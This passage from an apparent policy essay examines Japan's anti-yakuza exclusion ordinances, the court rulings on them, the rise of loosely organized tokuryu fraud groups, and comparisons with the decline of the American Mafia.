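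Saitama Prefectural Police, who enforce a similar ordinance north of Tokyo, define a benefit broadly. Selling a yakuza member something at full price counts, because he still receives the goods. So does lending him money, forgiving his debt or doing work for him. The ban applies only if the benefit helps the syndicate, so most cases depend on what the goods or services are for.

| Business | Banned | Allowed |
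| --- | --- | --- |
| Funeral hall | Hosting a syndicate's funeral for one of its own | Hosting a private family funeral for a yakuza |
| Car rental | Renting out a car that the company knows will take members to a syndicate meeting | Renting out a minibus for a company outing and learning later that the customer was a yakuza |
| Services to an office | A property manager paying the syndicate's utility bills | A utility supplying the electricity and gas |
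| Office equipment | Signing a new lease while knowing that the customer is a syndicate | Finishing a lease that the company signed without knowing |

The police also say that a printer may not make business cards bearing a syndicate's crest, and that a garage may not fit bulletproof glass to a boss's car. A gas station may not let members park on its land when they gather at a nearby office. But a convenience store can sell a rice ball to a yakuza member, and a doctor can treat him.

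Press accounts have often made the ordinances sound stricter than they are. In DW's *Ranks of Japan's once-feared 'yakuza' shrink* (2022), the journalist Jake Adelstein describes a law that makes it illegal for a company to do any business with a gang member. Neither Tokyo's text nor Saitama's explanation of its own ordinance goes that far. Companies do often refuse yakuza altogether, but mostly because of their own contracts and fear of making a mistake.

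Businesses in Tokyo must not benefit yakuza members, anyone who pays a syndicate for permission to use its name, or, for three years, people who received certain orders under the Anti-Boryokudan Act. Members may not use someone else's name to hide their membership, and nobody may knowingly lend them a name. Saitama added its own ban on lending names in October 2026.

### Golf, weddings and "close associates"

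Under the ordinances and contract clauses, people who have never joined a syndicate but are close to one can also lose contracts and public work. These "close associates" are a wider and vaguer group than the associates in the police membership count. Saitama's police give the examples of someone who often plays in golf competitions that yakuza organize, frequently dines with a man he knows to be a member, or attends a boss's birthday party where many other members are present.

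Courts have had to decide when a person's ties to a yakuza member are too close. Nakamura (2019), a lawyer who summarized the rulings for Osaka's anti-boryokudan center in *共生者・密接交際者との関係遮断*, reports that the Osaka High Court set out a general approach in 2011. The court considered how the relationship began, when the person learned that the other was a yakuza member and how they responded, and how serious the contact was. In that case, attending weddings, sixtieth-birthday parties and golf competitions was enough to make the ties too close, although nobody showed that the person had helped the syndicate make money or commit crimes.

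Other cases were easier to decide. In 2012 the Tokyo District Court applied the label to a man who had been friends with a senior yakuza for more than 20 years. He had taken out a bank loan to buy an apartment and let the yakuza's girlfriend live there free. The two men had also committed fraud together. In 2016 the same court rejected the label for someone whose main link to the yakuza was being arrested on the same occasion as a man who claimed to lead a right-wing group tied to a syndicate. Prosecutors had dropped that case, and the judges found no concrete evidence of how the alleged offence involved yakuza.

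The high court's approach is sensible but hard to apply in advance. A builder with an old school friend in a syndicate can't know how many dinners with him a judge would accept, so it is safest to stop seeing him. This vagueness makes exclusion more effective, but it also burdens people who have done nothing wrong.

### The clause in the contract

Tokyo's ordinance asks businesses to put an exclusion clause in their written contracts. The clause should let a company cancel without notice if the other party, or an agent or broker, turns out to be a yakuza or someone close to one. It should also let the company require the other party to drop a subcontractor with such ties, and cancel the main contract if the other party refuses without good reason. The ordinance also asks property sellers and landlords to add a term against using the property as a syndicate office.

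Tokyo's government must include the clause in its contracts, but the ordinance says only that private businesses should "strive" to include it. A company that leaves it out breaks no rule, yet the clause has become standard across Japanese business. Miyake & Partners' *Critical Significance and Uniqueness of "Anti-Social Forces Clauses"* (2026), a law firm's guide for foreign investors, reports that courts consistently uphold the clause and have found it constitutional.

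Apart from the ordinance, a company has its own reason to include the clause. Without it, a landlord who discovers a syndicate office on his property may have to keep renting to it unless he can prove that the tenant broke the lease in some other way. The clause lets him end the lease by showing only that the tenant belongs to a syndicate.

Proving that someone is yakuza can be hard, because few members now hand out business cards. Saitama's police advise companies to look at a customer's appearance and conduct, search news reports and ask for a signed pledge. If doubts remain, a company can ask the police, who will confirm whether someone is a member as far as the case requires. In a 2011 notice, the National Police Agency told police forces to guard their information on yakuza strictly, but to share some of it so that exclusion could work. The files police had compiled to prepare for the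 Anti-Boryokudan Act became useful to banks and landlords.

### From a recommendation to prison

Most of Tokyo's penalties come slowly. Suppose a developer pays a yakuza to frighten tenants. The public safety commission can demand documents or send police officers to inspect the developer's office, but they may not use this power to investigate a crime. If the commission finds a violation, it recommends that the developer stop.

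If the developer pays again within a year, the commission can publish its name after giving it a chance to respond. For the following year, other businesses are also forbidden to provide benefits to the developer. If it pays again in that year, the commission can issue a formal order. Only disobeying the order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine of up to 500,000 yen. The developer would therefore have to pay the yakuza four times before committing a crime under this part of the ordinance, although police might charge it sooner under ordinary criminal law for arranging the threats.

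A business that helps a syndicate without paying for threats faces even milder consequences. The commission can publicly name it only if it provides another benefit within a year and that benefit is unreasonably generous. In Tokyo, a printer who kept selling crested cards to a syndicate at the usual price would apparently receive only recommendations.

A business in this position can also avoid the recommendation by reporting itself before the commission acts and promising in writing to stop. Japan Subculture Research Center calls this the "do tell, and we won't ask" clause. The clause does not cover anyone who paid yakuza to threaten people.

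Lawmakers later decided that this was too lenient for nightlife districts. Since October 2019, Tokyo has had special zones in parts of 18 wards and four cities, including Kabukicho, Roppongi and Ginza. A bar, restaurant or sex business there commits a crime the first time it knowingly pays a yakuza for protection or uses him as a bouncer, and so does the yakuza. A bar owner who turns himself in can receive a lighter sentence or none.

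Miyagi Prefecture, in the northeast, adopted similar zones in July 2023. In October 2024, according to Miyagi Prefectural Police, officers brought a case against four people, including a sex business operator who had paid members of the Sumiyoshi-kai through an employee. The same payment outside a zone would probably have led only to a recommendation.

To refuse to pay the yakuza, a business may need protection more than the threat of a fine. Under Tokyo's ordinance, anyone who threatens people for turning yakuza away, cancelling their contracts or helping members leave can be ordered to stop, and disobeying the order is an offence. Police must protect anyone a syndicate might harm for doing these things, and in Saitama they offer patrols and emergency alarms. In 2012, attackers in Kitakyushu, in Fukuoka, slashed people who worked at bars that displayed signs barring yakuza.

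### One member's day

A member of a designated syndicate who tries to open a bank account is asked to declare that he is not part of an antisocial force. Japan's associations of banks, credit unions and labor banks, along with Japan Post Bank and the farm and fishery cooperatives, warn in a joint notice to customers that they can close an account opened with a false declaration. They can also close an existing account if they find out that the holder is a yakuza. Because the warning comes from so many institutions, he has almost nowhere else to open an account.

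A yakuza member who opens a bank account by falsely declaring that he isn't one commits fraud, even if he only wants the account to pay his gas bill. In April 2014 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a member who had opened an account at Japan Post Bank in this way. The judges reasoned that the staff would not have given him the passbook and cash card if they had known he was a yakuza member.

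He meets similar clauses when he tries to rent an apartment or get a phone. If a friend signs for him, both of them might be breaking the ban on borrowed names. A hotel's terms probably let it turn him away. If he asks for a banquet room to hold a ceremony installing a new boss, a hotel in Saitama is supposed to check who he is and refuse if he is a yakuza.

Adelstein told DW that insurers could no longer cover a gang member's car. Nagano Prefectural Police reported in 2026 that they had arrested senior members of a Yamaguchi-gumi affiliate who had hidden their membership to buy a private pension policy. They also arrested the head of an Inagawa-kai affiliate for playing at a golf course that banned yakuza.

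Two Supreme Court rulings on yakuza golfers, issued on the same day in March 2014, show the limits of this kind of fraud. The court upheld the conviction of a man who had played at a club in Nagano, which had required its members to pledge that they would not bring yakuza as guests. It acquitted another who had played at courses in Miyazaki. He had written his real name and address on the reception form and nobody had asked whether he was a yakuza, so his silence alone did not amount to a lie.

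A yakuza member can still buy dinner, see a doctor and have electricity at home. Membership remains legal, but he can get many ordinary services only by lying about it, and police can prove the lie with the form he signed. That lie is fraud, which carries up to ten years in prison and is a far more serious charge than the petty ones police had used before.

Japan thus came closer to the Italian ban on membership than the drafters of its 1991 law had intended. But prosecutors still have to show that a yakuza member deceived a business about something that mattered to it, so a member can stay within the law if he rents from a landlord who knows he is yakuza, keeps his money in cash and does not play golf.

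### The five years after leaving

The standard version of the clauses treats a man who leaves a syndicate as a member until he has been out for five years, as Miyake & Partners explain. Without some delay, a syndicate could have members resign on paper and sign contracts for it the next day.

The five-year period comes mainly from the contracts and from the rules of particular industries. Tokyo's ordinance has no general five-year rule. A member comes off its list as soon as he leaves his gang, unless he has a recent order or a relevant conviction, or falls into another of its categories. The National Police Agency said in its 2011 notice that construction and securities, where syndicates were likely to look for money, already had systems to exclude both current and former members.

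For someone trying to start again after leaving the yakuza, these difficulties make each other worse. Most Japanese employers pay wages into a bank account, so a man without one has to explain why, and he may lose the job as a result. Without a job, he is unlikely to find a landlord who will accept him, even if the lease would allow it. Many leavers also have criminal records and no recent legal work to show an employer.

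The police and the anti-boryokudan centers in each prefecture encourage members to leave, protect them from their old colleagues and can lend them money to move. Councils of police, job centers, probation offices and companies then try to find them work. An agreement that began in 2016 also let prefectures place leavers outside their home areas, away from people who knew them, and 35 prefectures had joined it by March 2021.

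From 2015 to 2019, about 3,090 people left syndicates with official support, but only 149 of them, about one in 20, found work through the councils, according to figures that the National Police Agency (2021) gave to a government panel. No more than 38 found work this way in any one year. Some of the others probably found work through relatives or friends, so these figures do not show how many were unemployed.

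Between about 1,300 and 2,000 companies had signed up to hire people leaving the yakuza during those years. Even at the lower figure, there were dozens of companies for each person placed, so a shortage of employers cannot fully explain the results. Some companies may have signed up as a gesture, and others may have been in the wrong place or offered work that men in their fifties could not do. Nagano Prefectural Police were still appealing for employers in 2024, saying that leavers needed wages and a settled life to keep them from going back.

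In February 2022, the National Police Agency told police forces to help people who had left the yakuza open bank accounts for their wages, and the financial regulator asked banks to cooperate. A former member qualifies if he left with official support and has a job with one of the participating companies. These conditions are a sensible guard against false resignations, because police can vouch for him and his employer can confirm where the money comes from.

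But the scheme helps only people the councils place in jobs. If the councils still place only 30 or so a year, it can help only about that many, and everyone who left quietly or found a job alone must wait out the five years. Opening accounts to anyone whose departure the police had confirmed would reach far more people, but banks would have to accept more customers with no employer to vouch for them and would risk handling a syndicate's money.

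### Objections to exclusion

Yakuza have objected from the start that the rules punish them for their status. Masaru Takumi made this argument against the Anti-Boryokudan Act in 1992, and Shinobu Tsukasa, head of the Yamaguchi-gumi, made it against the ordinances. The objection is stronger against the exclusion clauses than against the act, because the act restricted demands for money, while under the clauses a member can lose his bank account or home even if he never uses the syndicate's name.

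The Supreme Court answered a version of this objection in March 2015, in a case about public housing in Nishinomiya, near Osaka. A city ordinance allowed the city to require tenants to leave if one of them was a yakuza member. The city found that a tenant was a member and told the household to leave. The tenant argued that this violated the constitution's guarantees of equality and of freedom to choose where to live.

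The judges ruled for the city, reasoning that a yakuza living in the building could threaten the peace of the other residents. They said he could stop being a yakuza by leaving his syndicate, and that the rule kept him out of city housing but did not stop him from living elsewhere. They also noted that he already rented another home and that the household had signed a pledge to move out if any of them proved to be a yakuza.

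The argument about choice is good for current members but much weaker for former members under the five-year rule, who have already made the choice the judges said was open to them. The point about living elsewhere also depends on private landlords, many of whom now use exclusion clauses of their own. Refusal by nearly all landlords is a much larger restriction than refusal by one, and the court had to judge only the city's refusal.

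In the Nishinomiya case, exclusion also reached the member's parents, who were living in the apartment and had to leave because of their son. Officials have tried to limit such effects on families. Nishitokyo City, in western Tokyo, explains in the guide to its ordinance that being a yakuza's relative, childhood friend or neighbor does not by itself count as associating with yakuza, and that the ordinance does not cover private relations with a member that are unconnected to his syndicate's activities.

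This protects a wife from the label, but not from losing a home her husband rented or insurance he bought. Families also come under suspicion because a yakuza could have a relative collect benefits for him, which Saitama's police give as the reason the ban has to cover benefits to people he names. Tokyo's ordinance requires officials to take care not to infringe residents' rights, but does not specifically protect families.

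Another objection is that the ordinances burden the wrong people. In *Yakuza pundit new laws unlikely to eradicate gangs*, a 2011 Japan Today interview, Atsushi Mizoguchi, a veteran writer on the yakuza, complained that the new law "does not penalize the boryokudan, but the citizens". A bar owner who pays a gang out of fear is a victim of extortion, but in the special zones he may also be committing a crime by paying.

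Supporters of the ordinances can reply that a bar owner can now refuse without sounding defiant, by telling the yakuza that he would lose his business if he paid. Outside the zones, enforcement moves in slow steps, which also gives him several chances to stop paying. This argument is persuasive where police can protect him. In Kitakyushu in 2012 they could not protect everyone who refused, and a law punishing payment there would have required bar owners to take risks on the state's behalf. The chance of a reduced sentence for owners who come forward helps only those who trust the police more than they fear the syndicate.

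### Out of crime, or only out of the syndicate

Exclusion seems to push people out of syndicates. *Japan's Designated Crime Gangs' Decline Continues*, a Nippon.com report on police data for 2023, attributes the growing number of leavers partly to the hardship that the ordinances cause. The police count doesn't show whether those people also stop committing crimes, because it leaves out everyone who has resigned.

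Most people who leave the yakuza also do so without official help. The number of yakuza fell by more than 50,000 between 2009 and 2019. In the second half of that decade, police helped about 620 people a year to leave, which would add up to only about 6,200 over ten years. Deaths and a lack of recruits explain part of the rest, but many thousands of men must have left without anyone finding them a job or checking what they did afterward.

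The criminologist Noboru Hirosue has interviewed many former members. In *だからヤクザを辞められない* (2021), a book on why yakuza cannot quit, he argues that the five-year rule keeps them from making a legal living, so some, no longer under their syndicates' discipline, turn to worse crimes than before. Police have found former yakuza in the tokuryu, so some leavers do go on offending, but these cases don't show how many, because police have little reason to notice the ones who stopped.

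In *Crime in the Making* (1993), Robert Sampson and John Laub reanalyzed records of 500 delinquent Boston boys and found that those who had stable jobs and marriages as adults were more likely to stop offending. A rule that makes stable work harder to get should therefore keep some people in crime. But the Boston men were not leaving organizations that had demanded lifelong obedience, and for a yakuza, breaking with his boss may matter as much as having a job.

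A fairer test would compare men who left the yakuza with similar men who stayed. Police counted 20,400 members and associates in 2023 and made 9,610 arrests among them. Some people may have been arrested more than once, but the baseline is still very high. Men who leave could therefore commit many more crimes than the average citizen and still commit far fewer than they would have inside a syndicate. Even this comparison would unfairly favor exclusion, since men who choose to leave are probably the most ready to change.

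The Anegasaki-kai, a small syndicate from Tokyo's Asakusa district, made its money by scalping tickets and running stalls at summer festivals. Tokyo's ordinance asks festival organizers to keep syndicates out, and the pandemic hurt the group's business further. According to DW, it had about 700 members in 2003 and 85 in 2021, and it announced in July 2022 that it was disbanding. Any of the 85 who had not joined another syndicate would then have been subject to exclusion clauses for five years while they looked for other work.

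## Checking what has taken the place of the old groups

When the Anegasaki-kai disbanded in 2022, as many as 85 people dropped out of the police count of yakuza, whatever they did afterward. When police suppress crime by one group, in one place or by one method, it can move to another. Criminologists call this displacement. To detect it, officials have to count crimes and measure the harm they do, whoever commits them.

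### What to count instead of members

Shootings are probably the most reliable thing to count, because they are hard to hide. Japan had ten in 2021 and one in 2025, according to the National Police Agency's annual gun report, and the number police linked to yakuza fell from eight to none.

Arrests of yakuza for extortion, their traditional crime, are less reliable because they depend on victims complaining and police investigating. Still, they fell 44 percent, from 453 in 2022 to 253 in 2025, while the number of members and associates fell 21 percent. These figures come from two Nippon.com summaries of police data, *Membership In Japanese Crime Syndicates Falls to New Low* and *As Japan's Organized Crime Gangs Decline, Fast-Moving Tokuryū Groups Increase Presence*.

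A total of all offences can hide a change in the kind of crime, because it counts a minor theft the same as a fraud that takes someone's pension. Police in Yamanashi Prefecture, west of Tokyo, recorded 3,292 offences in 2025, 149 fewer than the year before. Thefts such as shoplifting fell markedly, but telephone fraud and investment and romance scams on social media increased.

AFP's *Yakuza forces hit new low, police data shows* reports that losses from organized fraud and other crimes that police traced to tokuryu rose from 62 billion yen in 2019 to 263 billion yen in 2024. The number of yakuza fell by a third over the same years. Some of the rise in losses may come from police tracing more crimes to tokuryu than before, but recent fraud figures also show losses rising. In Tokyo, losses from "special fraud", the police term for scams run by telephone or online, rose 46 percent in a year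 to 34.4 billion yen in the first half of 2026, according to Tokyo Reporter's *Tokyo fraud losses surge 46% to staggering ¥34.4 billion* (2026). National losses for those six months passed 180 billion yen, the worst first half on record, according to *Japanese police to use fake accounts to fight 'tokuryu' crime groups* (2026), a Jiji Press story in Tuoi Tre News.

Losses are a good measure of fraud because victims usually find out what they lost, but a poor measure of cartels, whose customers may never know they are overpaying. Reuter therefore had to estimate the cost of New York's garbage cartel indirectly.

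The victims have changed too. A bar owner who paid protection money usually knew who was collecting it, whereas tokuryu often prey on old people who have never met them. News On Japan's *'Tokuryu' Criminal Gangs Target Elderly Victims with Refrigerator Trick* (2026) describes a scheme in which criminals persuade people to hide cash in the refrigerator, and thieves then enter the house and take it.

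### From hangure to tokuryu

Before police began talking about tokuryu, they worried about hangure, loose gangs of delinquents outside the syndicates. Many members came from motorcycle gangs and already knew each other, but they did not swear loyalty to a boss as yakuza did. One of the best known, Kanto Rengo, grew out of motorcycle gangs in Tokyo, and in 2012 some of its members beat a man to death in a nightclub after mistaking him for someone else. The National Police Agency classes hangure as "quasi-criminal gangs" and does not publish their names or numbers. By 2022 the agency was concerned that hangure were working with the syndicates on fraud and other crimes.

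Tokuryu have even less structure. The word combines the Japanese for "anonymous" and "fluid". An organizer advertises simple, well-paid work, known in Japan as a "dark part-time job", on social media or a job site. Applicants move to an encrypted messaging app, where the organizer often asks for a photo of their identity card and later uses it to threaten anyone who tries to back out. One recruit may telephone the victim, another collect the cash card and a third withdraw the money, often without any direct contact with one another.

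Once the people who carry out a crime have passed the money up, the group can break up, and the organizer can recruit different people for the next crime. Saitama Prefectural Police say that secure messaging keeps the core of the group anonymous while the people who carry out the crimes keep changing. Police in Yamanashi say the anonymous core takes the profits.

Some recruits are juveniles. Police took action against 1,322 people under 20 over tokuryu crimes in 2025, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Police Act on 1,322 Juveniles in "Tokuryu" Cases in '25* (2026). They included 116 robbery suspects, about 40 percent of all tokuryu robbery suspects. A police official said organizers seemed to give juveniles the jobs most likely to end in arrest, "effectively treating them as disposable".

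### What police found in 2025

Police took action against 12,178 people over tokuryu crimes in 2025, 2,073 more than the year before, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Police Take Action against 12,000 People over "Tokuryu" in 2025* (2026). About 40 percent of them had applied for dark part-time jobs. The largest group, 3,354 people, were suspected of breaking the law against moving criminal money, for example by handing over bank accounts. Another 3,075 were suspected of fraud. The number of drug suspects doubled to 1,887. Nippon.com reports only 6,679 arrests that year, probably because it counts only the main crimes that bring in money directly, such as fraud and drug dealing.

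Police took action against 7,335 yakuza that year, a record low. Some people may appear in both counts, since some yakuza also run tokuryu. The rise in tokuryu suspects also partly reflects police effort. In 2025 the National Police Agency set up an office to analyze intelligence on tokuryu, and Tokyo's police created a special team to investigate them.

Yakuza only slightly outnumbered tokuryu suspects in Japan's drug cases in 2025, according to Bernama, Malaysia's national news agency. Police investigated 14,574 people for drug offences that year, of whom 2,124 were yakuza. In a police survey of 1,006 people under investigation late that year, more than 40 percent of those in their twenties or younger had been in touch with dealers online. Dealers who find customers on social media have less need of a syndicate's territory.

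The National Police Agency also published its first analysis of how syndicates and tokuryu work together. It found that syndicates had taken control of some tokuryu and so expanded into more kinds of crime, while some tokuryu made money by using the syndicates' power and connections. Tokuryu played a key part in connecting Japanese and foreign gangs in frauds run from abroad.

In 2024, Saitama's police brought a case against members of the Sumiyoshi-kai and a tokuryu for fraud and illegal property dealing. More recently, Tokyo police have arrested 39 people over a telephone fraud ring that allegedly took about 2.2 billion yen from some 500 victims. They suspect that some of the money went to the Kudo-kai, Nomura's former syndicate, according to Tokyo Reporter's *Fraud ring funneled cash to yakuza, police fear* (2026). If they are right, a syndicate can still earn money from dozens of people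 who are not on its roster.

### Why designation and exclusion miss them

Japan's two main tools against the yakuza both depend on features that most tokuryu lack.

| What the rules rely on | Yakuza syndicate | Tokuryu |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A lasting group that officials can name and invite to a hearing | Has a name, offices and a registered leader | May break up after a few crimes |
| Ranks under a leader | Fixed | Recruits take orders from someone they may never identify |
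| A high share of members with criminal records | Common | Many recruits are young and new to the group |
| Threats that trade on the group's name | The usual way of collecting money | Callers pretend to be officials or relatives |
| People whom a bank or landlord can check with police | Police hold files on members | Police may have no file until they make an arrest |

Changing the tests for designation would not help much. If officials designated the ring that Tokyo police are investigating, the Anti-Boryokudan Act would let them order its members to stop using the ring's name to demand money. But the ring's alleged leader is suspected of posing as a city official to get a woman's cash card, a trick that could work only if she did not know a criminal group was involved.

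Exclusion fails for a similar reason. A bank can turn away a yakuza member because police will confirm his membership, but a tokuryu can buy an account that someone with a clean record has already opened. The exclusion clause doesn't prevent this, because the person who signed it truthfully declared that he had no gang ties.

Recruits still break ordinary laws against fraud, theft and robbery, so the difficulty is finding the person behind them. RICO covers loose groups, but prosecutors would still need to know whom to charge.

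### Going after the organizers

In October 2026, Ziegler reported in *Japans Polizei erzielt Erfolge gegen Tokuryu-Gruppen trotz Problemen bei der Fahndung* that Tokyo's special team was having some success against tokuryu groups, but that the people behind them were still hard to reach. Police elsewhere have caught a few suspected organizers. In Kyoto they arrested a 26-year-old man who they believe was a top-level planner of thefts between December 2025 and March 2026, according to News On Japan's *Police Arrest 'Tokuryu' Mastermind in Kyoto Criminal Network* (2026).

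*Prosecutors to Focus on Identifying "Tokuryu" Crime Group Leaders* (2026) reports that on November 27, 2026, Japan's Supreme Public Prosecutors Office announced a plan to concentrate on identifying and punishing the leaders of tokuryu. The office is willing to offer plea bargains to members, and Tokyo's prosecutors will set up a dedicated team on January 1, 2027. Plea bargains may help less than they did against the Mafia. Gravano had worked beside Gotti for years and could describe his orders to a jury, but a recruit who has never met his boss may be able to offer only an account name on a messaging app. People in the middle, who hire recruits or manage the money, would make better witnesses.

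The money may be easier to follow than the messages. More than half of the money lost to special fraud moves by bank transfer, and many of the receiving accounts were bought illegally. Police handled about 4,300 cases of account trading in 2024, a record, even though tougher penalties had been in force since 2011. The average account cost about 35,000 yen, 50 percent more than a decade earlier. Some people also keep their own accounts and forward criminal money for a fee, which they call a "part-time remittance job".

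In June 2026 the Diet raised the maximum penalty for trading accounts from one year in prison or a fine of 1 million yen to three years or 5 million yen. It also made the remittance jobs a crime. The most unusual change, which will take effect by early June 2027, lets police sell decoy accounts to criminals. A bank will open an account under a fictitious name, and an officer posing as a seller will answer an online advertisement and hand it over. When stolen money arrives, the bank will freeze the account immediately so that the victim can recover it. Police also hope to trace transfers between accounts to find the one the organizers control.

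The trap could deter buyers even if police sell only a few accounts. To use invented figures, suppose a ring passes 3 million yen through each account it buys, and one account in 20 belongs to the police. The ring would lose an average of 150,000 yen per account, more than four times the purchase price. A careful ring could reduce its losses by testing each account with a small transfer. Freezing an account immediately protects the victim but warns the ring, so police may sometimes have to choose between saving the money and following it.

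### Whether the campaign pushed crime into tokuryu

Police have found current and former yakuza at the core of tokuryu, so some displacement has clearly happened. Exclusion gave them a motive, since a man who cannot rent an office or open a bank account has reason to prefer crimes he can direct by telephone. Former members also struggle to find legal work, which may add to the motive.

But most of the people police caught in 2025 were probably never yakuza. About 70 percent were under 40, and many had simply answered an advertisement. Telephone fraud was common in Japan by 2004, years before the first exclusion ordinances. It has also grown in countries that ran no campaign against the yakuza. Victims of internet crime reported losses of $3.5 billion to the FBI in 2019 and $16.6 billion in 2024, nearly a fivefold rise. The losses that Japanese police traced to tokuryu rose about fourfold.

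This comparison is rough, because the American figure covers more kinds of crime and depends on how many victims report them. But it suggests fraud would have grown in Japan even if the syndicates had kept all their members. The campaign probably gave the new groups some experienced organizers, and perhaps some connections, without creating the fraud business.

A better test would compare places that adopted exclusion early with places that adopted it late. That would be hard to do in Japan, because all the prefectures adopted their ordinances within about 18 months and a caller in one prefecture can defraud someone in another. Researchers could instead follow a sample of men who left the syndicates and see how many were later charged with fraud.

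The yakuza have not given up all their old business to the newcomers. In 2025, Saitama's police recorded 120 orders under the Anti-Boryokudan Act to stop illegal demands, 77 of which concerned protection money or payments for bouncers. A single prefecture cannot show the national trend, but the yakuza are evidently still pressuring some bars.

### What the American families still do

Most of the recent American cases involve gambling. In the poker case of October 2025, prosecutors alleged that the defendants cheated wealthy players with electronic card-counting machines and special tables. By late July 2026, 15 of the 31 original defendants had pleaded guilty (DeStefano, 2026, *Angelo Ruggiero Jr., of Queens, Nicholas Minucci, of East Northport, plead guilty*). One was Angelo Ruggiero Jr., a reputed Gambino member whose father had been close to John Gotti. He admitted conspiring to commit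 wire fraud and faced a likely sentence of about four to five years at a hearing set for December 8. DeStefano later reported that a court released him on bail in August for medical treatment.

Joseph Lanni, whom the FBI considers a Gambino captain, pleaded guilty to running an illegal gambling business. Reputed members of the Bonanno and Genovese families have refused plea bargains. The trial of former Portland Trail Blazers head coach Chauncey Billups and several other defendants will not begin until March 2027, according to Law360's *Ex-NBA Coach's Rigged Poker Game Trial Pushed To 2027*.

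In New Jersey, eight more defendants pleaded guilty in June 2026 in a case about the Lucchese family's poker clubs and online betting, which prosecutors linked to $4.8 million (New Jersey 101.5, *These NJ towns hosted alleged mob poker clubs*, 2026). In October 2026, John Alite, a former Gambino enforcer who later became a town councilman, was indicted on charges of loan-sharking and extortion. He allegedly threatened borrowers with violence (Knapp, *Former Gambino mob enforcer turned NJ councilman indicted on loansharking, extortion charges*, 2026). Because he had left the family, the charges are little evidence of what it does now.

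These sums are small by the Mafia's old standards. The poker games allegedly took up to $7 million altogether. Even before adjusting for inflation, that is less than a fifth of what Reuter estimated New York's garbage cartel overcharged in 1980 alone. The Kudo-kai's alleged telephone fraud ring took roughly twice as much as the poker games.

*Gambling scandal involving NBA figures shows how mob has made a comeback* (DeStefano, 2025) cites experts who said that Italian organized crime was returning. But the timing of an indictment depends on when prosecutors are ready to bring a case, and the families may have been running such games all along. Changes in the FBI's staffing and priorities make a trend even harder to judge. In the 1980s Frank Storey, a supervisor in New York, directed 140 agents against the five families, according to *419* (Jerri Williams, 2026), an episode of a podcast about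 the FBI. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the bureau made counterterrorism its priority and moved hundreds of agents away from criminal work.

The shift did not end large Mafia cases. In January 2011, federal prosecutors announced charges against 127 people in one day. But a fall in the number of cases after 2001 could mean less crime or fewer investigators. Similarly, a new case may come from a chance informant rather than growth in the families' business.

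### Whether the old rackets ended or changed hands

Prices can help show whether a racket ended or passed to another group. If one had taken over New York's garbage cartel, customers would have gone on paying inflated bills. City officials reported in the late 1990s that bills had fallen, which suggests that the old racket ended, at least for a time. In construction, the carpenters' union recently expelled a Genovese captain, which points more to survivors of the old organization than to a new one.

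Other groups did take over some gambling. In 2006 a federal jury in Manhattan convicted Alex Rudaj and several associates of racketeering. Their group, whose leaders were mostly Albanian American, had used violence to push into gambling clubs in Queens that the Lucchese family had controlled. To take over the clubs, the group had to make itself known to their owners and to its rivals, which gave prosecutors witnesses and an enterprise to charge under RICO.

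Other groups now commit more violence than the Mafia families do, but often in different kinds of crime. In July 2026 federal prosecutors charged a dozen alleged members of Bad Boys 7, part of the Trinitarios gang, with racketeering conspiracy. ABC7 New York's *Suspected gang bust tied to influencer's murder, racketeering charges* (2026) reports that they allegedly committed at least five murders, along with armed robberies and carjackings, in New York and New Jersey. None of these crimes requires control of a union or an industry, so they are poor evidence that the gang took over the Mafia's business.

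## Judging how much of the decline the campaigns caused

Other things weakened organized crime during the campaigns. American unions lost members and states opened lotteries. Japan's asset boom ended shortly before the Anti-Boryokudan Act took effect, and its population aged. Any of these changes might have shrunk the families or the syndicates even if police had done nothing new, so their decline after the campaigns began doesn't prove that the campaigns caused it.

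### The case for the prosecutors

Finckenauer said law enforcement had "severely crippled" the American Mafia. James Jacobs made this case most fully. In *Cosa Nostra* (1999), he and Gouldin wrote that the campaign had left the families' survival in doubt and was a model for other countries.

Jacobs bases his argument partly on a contrast between two periods. In *The rise and fall of organized crime in the United States* (2020), he wrote that the families faced little risk while Hoover ran the FBI and many local police were corrupt. After Hoover's death in 1972, the FBI made the families a top priority. The families were most powerful in the 1970s and 1980s and declined under constant prosecution.

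New York's garbage trade provides the best evidence for this view. The cartel had survived state lotteries, the decline of the unions and 14 criminal investigations. In the mid-1990s, businesses still needed their waste collected, and much the same companies were collecting it, but bills fell by roughly 30 percent within a few years of the criminal case and the new licensing rules. It is hard to think of a social change that would have cut prices so quickly in that one industry.

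Jacobs did not claim that prosecutors did everything. He wrote that their work coincided with social and political changes that also weakened the families.

### The case for social change

John Kroger, a former Mafia prosecutor, gave those changes most of the credit. A Cato Institute commentary quotes the writer Adam Gopnik's summary of Kroger's 2008 book *Convictions*, according to which the Mob was defeated "not by charges but by changes". State lotteries drew customers away from the numbers game, an illegal lottery. Internet pornography hurt the sex trade, and credit cards gave borrowers an alternative to loan sharks. The commentary adds legal casinos to the list. Kroger's opinion carries some weight because he had reason to credit his own cases instead.

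Reuter and Tonry point to the weakening of institutions that the families had relied on. Unions lost power after 1970, so a strike threat was worth less. In the Northeast and Midwest, the families had long-standing arrangements with political machines, party organizations that traded jobs and favors for votes, but these machines broke down. Big-city police forces also became more professional, so officers were harder to bribe.

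The Mafia families also found it harder to recruit. According to *Beyond Goodfellas and The Godfather*, most American cities still had working-class Italian neighborhoods in the 1970s, where the families could recruit recent immigrants. Those neighborhoods shrank as Italian Americans joined the mainstream.

Reuter (1995), in *The decline of the American Mafia*, blamed both federal action and the Mafia's own conservatism, and compared its fate to the Soviet Union's. The membership rules are a good example of that conservatism. A family that accepted only men of Italian descent was bound to run short of recruits as the old neighborhoods emptied. Looser rules would have let it recruit elsewhere, but they would also have made it easier for undercover agents to get in. The FBI agent Joseph Pistone almost became a member even under the strict rules.

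### Testing the American explanations by timing

Prosecutors made little use of RICO in the decade after it passed in 1970, and Jacobs counts the 1970s as part of the Mafia families' peak. The damage came when investigators began using the law, which supports the view that enforcement mattered and that passing the law was not enough.

Several of the social changes fit the timing of the decline less well. New Hampshire opened the first modern state lottery in 1964 and New York followed in 1967, long before the families lost their hold on industries. Internet pornography spread in the mid-1990s, after prosecutors had convicted more than 20 bosses. Unions were losing power throughout the 1970s, yet the Commission was still taking its 2 percent from concrete contracts in the early 1980s. Even a weakening union was useful to a family as long as it could still stop work on a building site.

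Membership figures suggest that much of the decline may have had other causes. Estimates for 1966, 1988 and about 2000 imply that membership fell by about 4 percent a year before 1988, a period mostly free of mass indictments, and by about 5 percent a year afterward. The estimates are probably too rough to settle the matter, since the first two are only minimums. The families were also near the height of their power while their membership was falling, so membership is a poor measure of how much they controlled.

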